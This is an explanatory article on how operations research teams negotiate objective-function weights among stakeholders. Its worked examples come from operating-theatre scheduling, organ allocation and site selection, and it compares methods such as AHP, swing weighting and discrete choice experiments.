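# How operations research teams negotiate objective weights among competing stakeholders

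## What a weight in an objective function does

Operations research uses mathematical models to plan work and share out scarce resources. Its central tool, optimization, finds the decision that best serves a goal from a set of possible decisions. According to *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023), the method rose to prominence in the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when it was applied to problems ranging from wood production to the allocation of air forces.

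Hospitals plan surgery with operations research models, transplant networks rank patients with them, and school districts set timetables with them. Most of these organizations have more than one goal. A hospital wants to treat many people and also to reach the sickest first, but it cannot use the same hour of operating theatre time for both. Before a computer can choose a plan, someone has to write an *objective function*, the formula whose value the computer tries to maximize or minimize. The usual way to fit several goals into one formula is to multiply each by a number, called its *weight*, and add up the results. The *stakeholders*, meaning the people who help make the decision or are affected by it, have good reason to argue about the weights, because changing one can put a different person at the front of the queue.

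### The weighted sum and its exchange rates

British civil servants learn the formula from the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024). Multi-criteria decision analysis is the family of methods for comparing options on several goals at once, and its standard model is

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

V is an option's total score. Each v belongs to one *attribute*, something the formula counts, such as waiting time or distance. Days, miles and patients can't be added together, so a *rating scale* first converts each raw measurement to a number, here from 0 to 1 (the guide uses 0 to 100). Modellers call this step normalization. The w's are the weights, which by convention add up to 1.

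Suppose each rating scale simply divides the raw amount by a fixed number, R₁ for the first attribute and R₂ for the second. One extra unit of the first attribute then adds w₁/R₁ to the total, and one extra unit of the second adds w₂/R₂. So one unit of the first makes up for the loss of

(w₁/R₁) ÷ (w₂/R₂)

units of the second. This is the *exchange rate* between the two attributes. The weights supply half of it and the divisors supply the other half.

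People often set an exchange rate without noticing. The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a British manual, describes a family choosing among seven toasters priced from £18 to £30. Out of 100 points of weight, the family gives 30 to the £12 price range and 15 to the difference between the two grades of toasting evenness on their shortlist. These weights imply that the family would pay £6, half of £12, for the better grade, though nobody mentions that figure.

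The rate at which one criterion offsets another stays constant only if the rating scales are straight lines. The Government Analysis Function gives an example of a curved scale for a crisis response service, where going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points out of 100, while going from 180 to 200 adds about 10. The weight on call capacity is the same in both cases, but the 20 extra calls offset about five times as much on the other criteria at the low end as at the high end.

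A weighted sum also assumes that the trade-off between any two attributes does not depend on the level of a third. If people keep answering "it depends" when an analyst asks them to compare two attributes, the assumption has probably failed, and the guide recommends redefining the attributes before continuing.

### One operating session, scored three ways

Suppose an operating session has time for either four short operations, each with an urgency of 1, or one cancer operation with an urgency of 8. The hospital measures throughput, which is the number of patients treated, and the total urgency of those patients. The four short operations score 4 on throughput and 4 on total urgency, while the cancer operation scores 1 on throughput and 8 on total urgency.

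Let w be the weight on throughput, which leaves 1 − w for urgency. A modeller who divides throughput by 4 and urgency by 8, the largest amount of each on offer, gets

- short cases: w × 4/4 + (1 − w) × 4/8 = 0.5 + 0.5w
- cancer case: w × 1/4 + (1 − w) × 8/8 = 1 − 0.75w

The first line is larger when w exceeds 0.4, so above that weight the short cases win.

A colleague divides throughput by 8 instead, perhaps because the hospital's busiest sessions hold eight operations. The short cases then score 0.5 at any weight and the cancer case scores 1 − 0.875w, so the short cases score higher only when w exceeds about 0.57. A third modeller might score the worse option on each attribute 0 and the better one 1, and the threshold would then be 0.5.

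| Rating scales | Short cases, at w = 0.5 | Cancer case, at w = 0.5 | Short cases win if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput ÷ 4, urgency ÷ 8 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| Throughput ÷ 8, urgency ÷ 8 | 0.50 | 0.5625 | 0.57 |
| Worse option 0, better option 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, the hospital may operate on four people, operate on one, or find the two options tied, depending on how the objectives are scaled, even though nobody has changed their mind about patients. Choosing the short list means three more patients and four fewer urgency points, so it wins whenever one more patient is worth more than 4/3 of an urgency point. All three thresholds express that same exchange rate. A committee that agrees on "50 per cent throughput, 50 per cent urgency" has not settled how to trade patients against urgency until it also writes down the scales.

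A weight measures how much it matters to go from the bottom of a particular scale to the top. Analysts have known this for decades and still get it wrong. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, collected warnings from textbooks, including one that a change in an attribute's range can change the ranking of the options. They had watched students say they understood the point and then go back to weighting by intuitive importance, for which, they wrote, "there is no mathematical definition". UK Treasury guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), uses the example of buying a family car. Any buyer will call safety very important, but if every car on the shortlist is about equally safe, safety should get a low weight.

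A modest change in weight can also change which option ranks first. In the Treasury's worked example, option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. Moving ten percentage points of weight onto the second criterion, where C is strongest, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) reports that at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, even managers who are willing to name weights struggle to interpret them, and tuning the weights can take many expensive runs without producing a plan they like.

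The urgency measure deserves the same suspicion as throughput. Summing urgency across patients treats four people at urgency 1 as equal to one person at urgency 4. If the hospital used average urgency instead of the total, the threshold in the first row of the table would rise from 0.40 to about 0.54. The choice between total and average is part of the attribute's definition, which a stakeholder who has come to argue about weights is unlikely to examine.

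### The efficient frontier, and what weights cannot reach

Some options lose under any weights. Here are four invented plans for a week in one operating theatre.

| Plan | Operations | Urgency points | On the efficient frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| Mixed | 16 | 50 | Yes |
| Cancer | 10 | 80 | Yes |
| Slack | 14 | 48 | No: Mixed is better on both |

An option is on the *efficient frontier* if improving it on any one goal means doing worse on another. Stakeholders can reject Slack without a view about how patients compare, but they need one to choose among the other three. Analysts can also map the frontier and let stakeholders explore it, as *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* did for US donor lungs.

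Mixed is on the frontier, but no set of weights makes the weighted sum pick it. Short does four more operations than Mixed for ten fewer urgency points, so Mixed beats it only if an operation is worth less than 2.5 urgency points. Cancer does six fewer operations than Mixed for thirty more urgency points, so Mixed beats it only if an operation is worth more than 5. No value meets both conditions. The weighted sum picks Cancer when an operation is worth less than 4 urgency points and Short when it is worth more, so raising the weight from just below 4 to just above it doubles the number of operations and halves the urgency points.

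On a graph of the two goals, the straight line from Short to Cancer is at 56 urgency points for 16 operations. Mixed has only 50 points for the same number of operations, so it lies in a dent below the line and no weights will select it. Ceyhan calls such a plan "unsupported". With 60 points, Mixed would lie above the line and some weights would select it. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) gives the general result that a weighted sum with every weight above zero always lands on the frontier, but is certain to be able to reach all of it only when the frontier has no dents. Frontiers often have dents when the choices are among whole operations, bus routes or timetables. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) adds that weighted sums tend towards extreme solutions. Surgeons and managers who negotiate only over weights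 may therefore never see a compromise that both would have accepted.

### Minimum requirements, priority orders and targets

A *constraint*, or minimum requirement, rules out every option that fails to meet it. If the team requires at least 15 operations and then maximizes urgency, Mixed finally wins. Raising the minimum to 17 selects Short, while lowering it to 10 selects Cancer. Stakeholders now have to argue over the minimum instead of the weight, and the minimum also implies a trade-off between operations and urgency. Setting it at 15 gives up thirty urgency points compared with Cancer, or five for each extra operation.

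A constraint also turns a goal into a threshold. Gains on other goals can't make up for falling below it, and exceeding it adds nothing to the objective. Laufer and colleagues consider constraints a weak way to build ethics into a model for that reason, since solutions tend to "bump up against" them. A developer who maximizes profit under a quota of rent-stabilized flats will tend to build no more of them than the quota requires. Laufer and colleagues also compare two ways to run a city's transport. Private firms can maximize profit while meeting a contractual level of access for poor neighbourhoods, or a public agency can maximize access within a budget. Both models include access and money, but the level of access across neighbourhoods could differ vastly between them.

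Under a *strict priority order*, which mathematicians call lexicographic, a lower goal counts only when options tie on every higher one. If throughput comes first, Short wins, and it would still win if Cancer delivered 800 urgency points. A committee would be unlikely to approve a weight that favored throughput so heavily, but strict priority orders have governed real queues. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes US organ allocation policy, and its older rules offered many organs zone by zone around the donor hospital. As the OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* points out, a candidate in a farther zone could not overtake one in a nearer zone, however sick the farther candidate became.

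*Goal programming* sets targets instead of seeking as much as possible of each goal. Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson introduced it in 1955, and *Solving Inverse Problems for Steady-State Equations using A Multiple Criteria Model* (2019) gives its form. The decision maker chooses a target for each goal, the model measures how far an option overshoots or falls short, and the computer minimizes the sum of those gaps, each multiplied by a penalty. Suppose the targets are 18 operations and 60 urgency points, and the penalty is 3 for each missing operation, 1 for each missing urgency point, and 0 for overshooting. The total penalties are then 20 for Short, 6 + 10 = 16 for Mixed, and 24 each for Cancer and Slack, so Mixed is the best option.

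The penalties act as weights, but the targets affect the result just as much. If the urgency target is raised to 80, Cancer becomes the top-ranked plan with the penalties unchanged. If the targets are lowered to 14 operations and 48 urgency points, Slack and Mixed tie at zero, although Mixed is better on both measures. The method looks for an acceptable plan, and whoever sets the targets decides what is acceptable.

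### Disputes over facts, weights and authority

Suppose the hospital publishes its list for the operating session, and people object. An anaesthetist says the fourth short operation will overrun. This is a dispute about a fact, and the theatre's records can do much to settle it. A surgeon and a manager accept every number but disagree about whether one more patient is worth 4/3 of an urgency point. This is a dispute about a weight, which better records will not settle. A patients' group then asks why a surgeon and a manager get to decide. The group is objecting to who set the weight, though it may accept the weight itself.

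In a real meeting, people mix these objections together, and the urgency score makes that easy to do. The cancer patient's 8 combines a forecast of what happens if the operation waits with a view of how bad that would be. The Government Analysis Function warns against ratings that mix performance with how strongly people want it, so its guide separates two roles. Subject matter experts report how each option performs and should keep their preferences out of it, while "decision stakeholders" supply the preferences, including the weights. If one person holds both roles, as a senior surgeon on a scheduling committee might, the separation depends on that person's self-discipline.

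In the experience of the Department for Communities and Local Government, interest groups often disagree more about weights than about scores, but some of those disagreements don't affect the ranking. The father in the toaster example thought evenness deserved more weight, so his daughter doubled it from 15 to 30. His favourite and the leading toaster both had the top grade for evenness, so both benefited and the leader stayed first. When the ranking does change, the department suggests carrying two or more sets of weights forward, because people can sometimes agree on an option without agreeing on the weights.

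Rerunning the model under other weights cannot answer the patients' group. The department's manual calls the choice of whose preferences should count most "ultimately political" and asks analysts to face it openly. But under its own procedure, a smaller set of participants fixes the final weights after a group discussion. These are usually the decision maker or the most senior people present, on the grounds that they can see more of the trade-offs. The 2024 guide takes formal preferences only from the appointed decision stakeholders, and everyone else has to exert influence through them. Senior people may well have a wider view, but they also have interests of their own. Laufer and colleagues imagine a company board deciding what to do with its earnings. The board may put dividends first if it has no union representatives and move money into pay if it does, even though the company's accounts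 are the same in both cases.

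## How weights are drawn from people and combined

Few people think of their values as numerical weights, so a hospital's surgeons, managers and patients may struggle if each is asked to write down three weights that add up to 1. The Government Analysis Function also warns that direct ratings of how strongly someone prefers one thing to another are hard to repeat. Analysts therefore use *elicitation*, which covers any structured way of getting people to state or reveal how they trade goals against each other. Different questions can produce different weights from the same person, even when that person's values haven't changed.

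### Comparing attributes two at a time

Thomas Saaty, a mathematician, developed the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP) in the 1970s. A participant compares two attributes at a time, says which is more important, and rates how much more on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme difference). Comparing every pair takes three comparisons for three attributes and 28 for eight.

Suppose a transplant physician compares medical urgency, survival after the operation, and proximity to the donor hospital. She rates urgency as 3 times as important as survival and 5 times as important as proximity, and survival as twice as important as proximity. The analyst enters these ratings in a table along with their reciprocals (if urgency scores 3 against survival, survival scores 1/3 against urgency). The analyst then takes the geometric mean of each row, which for three numbers is the cube root of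 their product, and divides each mean by the sum of all three, 3.804, to get the weights.

| | Urgency | Survival | Proximity | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.466 | 0.65 |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.874 | 0.23 |
| Proximity | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.464 | 0.12 |

Saaty himself used matrix algebra. If A is the table of answers, his weights are the column of numbers w that satisfies Aw = λw, where λ is the largest value that allows a solution. Bozóki and Csató (2026) note in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* that the two procedures give the same weights for three attributes but can differ for four or more.

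The physician's answers are slightly inconsistent. She said urgency is 3 times as important as survival and survival is 2 times as important as proximity, which implies that urgency is 6 times as important as proximity, but she said 5. When answers are perfectly consistent, λ equals the number of attributes, n, and it rises as they become less consistent. Here λ is about 3.0037, so Saaty's index of inconsistency, (λ − n)/(n − 1), is about 0.0018. Dividing by 0.58, his average index for random answers about three attributes, gives a *consistency ratio* of about 0.003, far below his limit of 0.1. If she had called proximity 5 times as important as urgency, the ratio would have been about 1.2, and the analyst would have asked her to reconsider her answers.

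A low ratio means only that her answers agree with one another, and the question she was answering may still have no clear meaning.

### Objections to AHP, and the replies

The physician called survival twice as important as proximity without knowing how much either varied among the candidates. Parnell and Trainor's students habitually made the same mistake, which is part of the standard procedure in AHP. One of the Department for Communities and Local Government's main concerns about AHP is that people weight the attributes before anyone has set the rating scales.

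The 1 to 9 scale can force participants to be inconsistent. Someone who rates A as 3 times as important as B, and B as 5 times as important as C, should rate A as 15 times as important as C, but the scale stops at 9. There is also no theory linking the numbers to the phrases participants see, such as "strongly more important". If the physician's phrases really stood for the square roots of her numbers, roughly 1.7, 2.2 and 1.4, urgency's weight would fall from 0.65 to 0.49.

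The weights can even depend on whether participants say how much more important one item is than another or how much less, though logically this should make no difference. Bozóki and Csató give an example with five items and a consistency ratio of 0.08, which Saaty would have accepted. His method gives the second item the most weight, 39.0 per cent against 36.6 for the first. When the question is reversed, the first item gets the most, 40.6 per cent against 36.4 for the second.

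The longest argument has been about *rank reversal*, in which a new option changes the order of the old ones. In full AHP, participants compare the options as well as the attributes, and the analyst divides each option's score on an attribute by the total for all options. For example, suppose two transplant candidates are compared on urgency and survival, which have equal weights. A is four times as urgent as B, and B does three times as well on survival. A's score is half of 4/5 plus half of 1/4, or 0.525, and B's is 0.475, so A gets the organ. If a third candidate identical to A joins the list, A's score falls to half of 4/9 plus half of 1/5, or 0.322, and B's falls to 0.356, so B gets the organ even though neither A nor B has changed.

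The change comes from the divisors. The urgency total rose from 5 to 9 and the survival total only from 4 to 5, so a unit of urgency now offsets about 0.56 units of survival instead of 0.8, although nobody chose the new rate. In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) called AHP's rankings "arbitrary" and blamed the assumption that people can weight attributes without regard to the options being compared. He wanted to combine AHP with multiattribute utility theory, in which the weights and the rating scales depend on each other.

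Saaty replied in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* that a reversal is sometimes right. In his example, a woman prefers hat A to hat B until the shop assistant finds another hat just like A. She then buys B because she doesn't want to meet someone in the same hat. In Saaty's figures, A leads by 0.6 to 0.4 at first, and B wins with 0.51 once the copy is added. But Saaty also changed the judgment about rareness, from equal to 6 to 1 in B's favor. That change makes sense for hats, because a copy makes A less rare, but candidate A is just as ill when another patient has the same disease.

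Saaty also offered ways to keep the order fixed. An analyst can divide each score by the best score on that attribute instead of by the total, in which case A beats B by 0.667 to 0.625 with or without the copy. A new candidate who was far more urgent than A could still change the order, unless the divisor stayed fixed. Alternatively, participants can rate each option against fixed standards. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that rank reversal does not invalidate the method, but that users have to work out which situations suit it. That seems right for organs. The US transplant network planned to rate candidates on fixed scales and to use AHP only to inform the weights, so a duplicate patient would not change the order, though the problem of the missing ranges remains.

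Alvin Roth, an economist who shared the 2012 Nobel prize for work on matching markets, raised another concern about that plan in *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021). He described AHP as an orderly way to aggregate opinions that cannot take account of how the weights would affect transplant outcomes, or the incentives for diagnosis and treatment. A person who favours urgency in a survey may not have considered how doctors will respond once urgency earns points. Hospitals in Germany had already responded to such incentives by manipulating data to move their patients up the waiting list for livers. *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* (Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues, 2020) recalls the resulting scandals of 2011 and 2012.

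The network's defence is that it never meant AHP to settle policy alone, and that it planned to run computer simulations of any proposed score before a vote. Alcorn, a strategist at the body that ran the network, says in *Prioritizing Organ Transplant Allocation using AHP* that hundreds of people took part in exercises on lungs, kidneys and pancreases, and that staff adjusted the exercise and its role in policy each time. Simulation addresses the first half of Roth's worry fairly well, but it addresses the second half only if the simulated doctors respond to incentives as real ones do.

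### Asking about ranges and about whole patients

In *swing weighting*, the analyst states the ranges first. The physician might face this question:

> A candidate is at the lowest-priority level on all three criteria: two years to live without a transplant, a 50 per cent chance of surviving five years after one, and a hospital 1,000 miles from the donor. You can change the time to live to two weeks, the chance of survival to 70 per cent, or the distance to 50 miles. Which one of these changes adds most to the candidate's claim? If that change is worth 100 points, how many points is each of the other two worth?

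Suppose a stakeholder gives urgency 100 points, survival 60 and distance 20. Dividing by the total of 180 gives weights of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11. If the survival range were half as wide, at 50 to 60 per cent, and each percentage point mattered equally, she should give survival 30 points, and the weights would become 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. With an AHP questionnaire, she would have had no reason to change her answer when the range narrowed.

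Swing weighting avoids the fault of asking for weights without stating the ranges, and it does not cap ratios at 9 or convert verbal labels into numbers. It also avoids rank reversal, provided the ranges stay fixed. Some analysts set each range from the best and worst options being considered, so a more extreme new option changes the range and they have to ask participants for their weights again. Participants still have to put numbers on their preferences, which many find hard.

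Swing weights can also look shocking to outsiders. In 1988 specialists at Nirex, the UK's nuclear waste company, gave cost a weight of 100 and safety a weight of 10 when comparing sites for a repository. The department's manual explains that they had already cut about 500 sites to 12, using safety as a major test, so the remaining differences in safety were small and the differences in cost were large. The weights also depended on valuing a life at £300,000, twice the figure that the radiological protection board then recommended. The specialists went on to rerun the model with weights that imitated other people's views:

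| Site | Specialists' weights | Economic view | National environmental view | Local view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellafield B | 87 | 88 | 72 | 71 |
| Site 6 | 85 | 86 | 77 | 68 |
| Offshore West Deep | 55 | 50 | 68 | 83 |

Each of the three sites ranks first of the nine under at least one set of weights. Nirex eventually pursued Sellafield B alone. Cumbria County Council refused permission for an underground laboratory there, and the inspector at the public inquiry backed the council. He did not object to the method, but he thought safety deserved more weight, and he used Nirex's model to argue that Site 6 had potential. Eliciting the weights properly had not settled whose weights should be used. Even the "local view" came from specialists guessing what local people wanted.

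In a *discrete choice experiment*, participants never state a weight. They choose between whole cases, such as these:

> Candidate A will die within one month without a transplant and has a 50 per cent chance of surviving five years after one. Candidate B would live for six months without a transplant and has a 70 per cent chance of surviving five years after one. They are alike in every other way. Who should receive the organ?

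Researchers put many such pairs to many people, vary the levels, and look for the weights that best predict the choices. A common model is

P(A chosen over B) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

where V is a weighted sum of each candidate's attributes. Suppose the best fit is 0.2 for each month less to live and 0.06 for each percentage point of survival. A leads by 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 on urgency, and B leads by 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 on survival, so the model predicts that about 55 per cent of people will choose B. The exchange rate is 0.2/0.06, so one month of urgency offsets about 3.3 percentage points of survival.

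The method shows respondents specific levels, so they don't have to judge abstract importance, as in AHP, or use a scale from 1 to 9. In this model, adding a third candidate doesn't change V(A) or V(B), so AHP's kind of rank reversal can't occur. However, the method needs many questions and respondents, and its results hold only for the levels shown. A simpler survey of trade-offs, *Attitudes, knowledge, and preferences of the Israeli public*, illustrates the second limit. When asked whether a kidney should go to someone aged 30 or someone aged 45 with a similar prognosis, 71.5 per cent had no preference. The researchers acknowledged that a wider age gap might have produced a stronger preference for the young.

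Other methods also derive weights from choices. In PAPRIKA, which New Zealand health officials have used for surgical waiting lists, people choose between pairs of patients who differ on two attributes. *Revealed preference analysis* uses decisions that people or institutions have already made.

### From many answers to one set of weights

A committee that publishes only its average weights hides whether its members were united or evenly split. Suppose five members put a weight of 0.9 on urgency and 0.1 on survival, and the other five do the reverse. The average is 0.5 on each, which no member proposed. Of three waiting candidates, X rates 1 on urgency and 0 on survival, Y rates 0 and 1, and Z rates 0.6 on both. With the average weights, Z scores 0.6 and the others 0.5, although five members would have chosen X and five Y. Z is every member's second choice, and the committee may welcome the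 compromise. But ten members who all favoured equal weights would have produced the same average and put Z first.

With AHP, the analyst can average people's comparisons instead of their final weights. AHP analysts use the geometric mean for this because an ordinary average can contradict itself. If one person says that urgency is 4 times as important as survival and another says it is 1/4 as important, the ordinary average is 2.125. The average is also 2.125 when survival is compared with urgency, so each attribute comes out about twice as important as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, treat this kind of inconsistency as a general problem, since a reasonable rule for averaging reasonable people's views can give an inconsistent result even when each person's views are consistent.

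Averaging people's comparisons can put a different item first than averaging their weights. Bozóki and Csató describe two people who compare five items. Under Saaty's procedure, both give the first item the highest weight, 23.06 per cent against 22.43 for the second. Any average of those weights keeps the first item on top. But if the analyst averages their comparisons and then calculates weights, the second item ranks first, with 23.12 per cent against 22.69, which contradicts a preference that both people share. Calculating the weights with geometric means avoids this.

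Averaging also gives members a reason to exaggerate. Suppose four members want a weight of 0.4 on urgency and a fifth wants 0.6. If all answer truthfully, the average is 0.44. If the fifth says 1.0, the average rises to 0.52, closer to that member's real view. The median, or middle answer, is 0.4 in both cases. Dietrich and List conclude that the median does reasonably well overall, though it has flaws. For example, if three people propose weights of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the median for each attribute is 0.3, so the medians add up to 0.9 instead of 1.

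The weights also depend on who takes part. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes an Australian study in which the general public mostly ranked principles of equity highest, such as priority for the sickest or for those who had waited longest, while health professionals mostly ranked principles of utility highest, such as giving the best organs to those likely to live longest. In a German interview study, by contrast, patients and their representatives favoured higher life expectancy. If 80 clinicians give urgency a weight of 0.3 and 20 patients give it 0.7, averaging over people gives 0.38. Averaging over the two groups gives 0.50, and each patient then counts as much as four clinicians. If the organizers list surgeons and physicians as separate groups, the figure drops to 0.43, so the result of weighting groups equally depends on who draws up the list.

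The remaining approach is to talk until people agree. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* describes workshops in which a facilitator seeks consensus on the weights and notes any remaining disagreement, so that the analyst can test whether it affects the ranking. Discussion can expose misunderstandings that averaging would not reveal, but it does not always produce agreement. The department's manual describes a two-day workshop on a council's social care budget. Participants scored dozens of options on protecting vulnerable people, promoting independence, and fitting the council's direction. They agreed that the first two should outweigh the third, but not on whether protection should outweigh independence, so they built the model with the weights that most of them favoured and kept a second set for testing.

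### Arrow, Harsanyi and comparing people

Two theorems often come up when people argue about group weights. Kenneth Arrow published the first in 1951. He considered rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He required a rule to work for any set of individual rankings, to rank X above Y if everyone does, and to order X and Y based only on how individuals order those two. He proved that the only rules that meet all these conditions make one person a dictator.

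Majority voting can fail to settle on one set of weights. For example, a surgeon might rank three sets P, Q, R, while a manager ranks them Q, R, P and a patient ranks them R, P, Q. Two of the three people prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P, so whichever set the hospital adopts, a majority would prefer another.

Arrow's theorem does not imply that group weights are meaningless or that every group's majority votes will cycle. With only two attributes, the group has one number to settle, and if each person prefers weights closer to their own ideal, the median ideal beats any other in a majority vote. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone, and a committee that averages weights uses strength of preference too. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this extra information does not avoid Arrow's result unless the committee can also compare one person's scale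 with another's.

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 looks more encouraging. It concerns *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is by a person's own lights. Suppose that every individual, and the group as a whole, chooses between gambles by maximizing expected utility. Suppose also that whenever every individual is indifferent between two gambles, the group is too. Then the group's utility must take the form

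W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

apart from a constant, where U₁ is the first person's utility and a₁ is the weight on that person. If everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same rated attributes, the group's weight on urgency is the same combination of the individuals' weights on urgency. That gives averaging a respectable foundation.

It does not supply the a's, the weights on each person's utilities. If one person's utilities are multiplied by ten and that person's a is divided by ten, every group decision stays the same. Suppose a patient rates plan P at 1 and plan M at 0, while a manager rates them the other way round. With equal a's, the plans tie. If the patient stands to lose years of life and the manager a performance bonus, most people would say that the patient's 1 is bigger, but surveying each person's own trade-offs can't show how much bigger. The throughput divisor raised the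 same problem for attributes. An analyst who makes each person's weights add up to 1 before averaging them has in effect decided that moving from the worst level of every attribute to the best counts equally for everyone. A committee can defend that as equal influence, but it does not measure who has more at stake.

Harsanyi's assumptions are open to dispute too. He assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but a surgeon and a manager may well disagree about them. His formula also rates tossing a coin between two equally deserving people no higher than simply picking one. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group might reasonably prefer the coin toss because it gives both people a chance.

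### Thirty-one citizens and ten experts

Some members of the German public suggested tossing a coin, independently of Diamond. Oedingen and colleagues ran six focus groups at Hannover Medical School in November and December 2018, with 31 people in total and four to seven per group. They left out transplant patients and transplant professionals, whose interests they expected to differ from the public's. Each group spent about two hours discussing which criteria should decide who gets an organ, and then each member ranked the criteria by placing five stickers on them.

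None of the groups decided how to allocate organs. They agreed that sex and financial status should play no part, and they treated medical compatibility as a precondition. They could not settle how to weigh urgency against the chance of success. When the facilitator described hypothetical patients to find out where one began to outweigh the other, people asked for more information, brought in criteria they had earlier dismissed, or declined to decide. Some participants with no experience of transplantation proposed choosing by dice, coin toss or lottery.

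The groups also disagreed about what the criteria meant. People with experience of transplantation saw waiting time as a sign of urgency, since patients get sicker as they wait, while people without that experience saw it as a question of fairness. Only the experienced groups discussed quality of life after the operation. An AHP questionnaire with a line for "waiting time" would have mixed these meanings.

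Oedingen and colleagues recommended a discrete choice experiment to put numbers on the trade-off. It would probably produce numbers, but unless it included an option to decline, as the Israeli survey did, it would also make the reluctance of people like these participants look like preferences. Their sample is weak evidence of how common such reluctance is, because it was small and local, with an average age of 56, and 25 of the 31 participants came through a health education programme.

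Taherkhani, Sepehri and colleagues (2019), in *Identification and weighting of kidney allocation criteria*, obtained weights from ten Iranian experts, most of whom made organ allocation policy. The researchers first asked the experts to rate 11 factors and kept eight. The experts rejected extra points for people who had once donated a kidney, for instance, because Iran permits the sale of kidneys. The experts then compared the remaining factors in pairs, using a version of AHP that replaces each number with a range to allow for hesitation. For example, "weak importance" stands for about 3, between 2 and 4.

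The experts gave utility two thirds of the weight and equity one third. Multiplying the weights down the hierarchy gave medical urgency 0.178, a predicted survival of more than five years 0.173, a perfect tissue match 0.131, and each year of waiting 0.0165. Urgency therefore offsets almost 11 years on the waiting list, a trade-off that does not appear in the questionnaire or the table of weights.

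Urgency ranked first partly because of the study's design. Predicted survival had a larger total weight, 0.25, but the researchers divided it among three bands, whereas urgency was a yes-or-no factor and kept its full 0.178. A factor's position in the hierarchy also affects the share of weight it can receive, and Taherkhani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about whether priority for the young belongs under equity or utility.

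They tested the weights on records from Tehran for the last three months of 2017, with 484 registered patients and 124 deceased donors:

| | Existing system | Experts' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adult recipients in the best group for expected survival | 36% | 54% |
| Average wait, all recipients | 1.7 years | 1.25 years |
| Average wait, urgent recipients | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |

Urgent patients waited longer under the formula that gave urgency the highest weight. The existing system filters the list by blood type and urgency before it considers anything else, which makes it close to a strict priority order. In the weighted sum, a good tissue match and a long predicted survival can together outweigh urgency. Taherkhani and colleagues count the shorter average wait as a gain in equity, but it could also mean that the formula passed over some of those who had waited longest. The survival figures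 are predictions, because the records did not show how the transplants turned out.

The researchers called the model robust because changing the balance between equity and utility by up to 50 per cent did not alter the patients' order. The test varied only the ten experts' numbers and included no one else's. A later study, *Ranking patients on the kidney transplant waiting list* (Taherkhani, Sepehri and colleagues, 2022), used the same weights to score 430,367 US transplant records and derived rules for a new patient-ranking system from those scores.

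## Operating-room schedules: surgeons, managers and patients

A hospital makes three decisions before a planned operation. It divides theatre time among specialties such as gynaecology and general surgery, usually in a timetable that repeats every week or two. It then chooses patients from each specialty's waiting list to fill the sessions. Finally, it puts each day's patients in order and tells them when to arrive.

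In *Addressing conflicting stakeholders’ priorities in surgical scheduling by goal programming*, Cappanera, Visintin and Banditori (2018) write that senior managers tend to want as many operations as possible, which raises revenue and shortens the average wait. Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses want an even workload, because overfull sessions bring overtime and risk. Bed managers want to avoid peaks on the wards, and patients want a fair wait. Surgeons may also lose income when they lose theatre time, because hospitals often pay them for each service, according to *Operating Room Scheduling*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare teaching slides. In *How to Improve Surgical Production and Stakeholders’ Satisfaction*, a study of two Portuguese public hospitals, Cabral adds that surgeons worry less about how busy a day is than about how many days they have to operate.

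These interests can conflict even over how to add capacity. *Hospital Operating Room Capacity Expansion* looks at a large hospital in the American Midwest that expected more surgical patients and could either build more operating rooms or run the existing ones for longer. The study compares how long patients wait for a surgery date, the chance that an operation starts on time, and profit, each of which matters most to a different group. Longer hours work only if staff agree to them, so the study also suggests contracts to encourage them to agree. Unlike a change in weights, a contract can compensate people who lose from a plan.

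Scheduling a single day's list also involves a trade-off. Suppose the first operation is equally likely to take 60 or 120 minutes, and the hospital must give the second patient an arrival time. If the patient arrives after 60 minutes, the theatre is never idle, but the patient waits 30 minutes on average. If the patient arrives after 120 minutes, the patient never waits, but the theatre is idle for 30 minutes on average. Between those times, scheduling the arrival one minute later cuts the expected wait by half a minute and adds half a minute to the expected idle time. Minimising a weighted sum of the two therefore gives an arrival time of 60 minutes if theatre time has the higher weight per minute, and 120 minutes if the patient's time does.

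### Dividing the week at Mount Sinai

Until 1999, the theatre manager at Mount Sinai Hospital in Toronto drew up the timetable with graph paper and a large eraser. Every surgical group saw a draft, and the manager went through many because satisfying one group usually meant changing another's hours. *Integrated Framework for Long-term Elective Surgery Management under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a Brazilian hospital where staff still built timetables by hand in spreadsheets, often taking more than two full working days.

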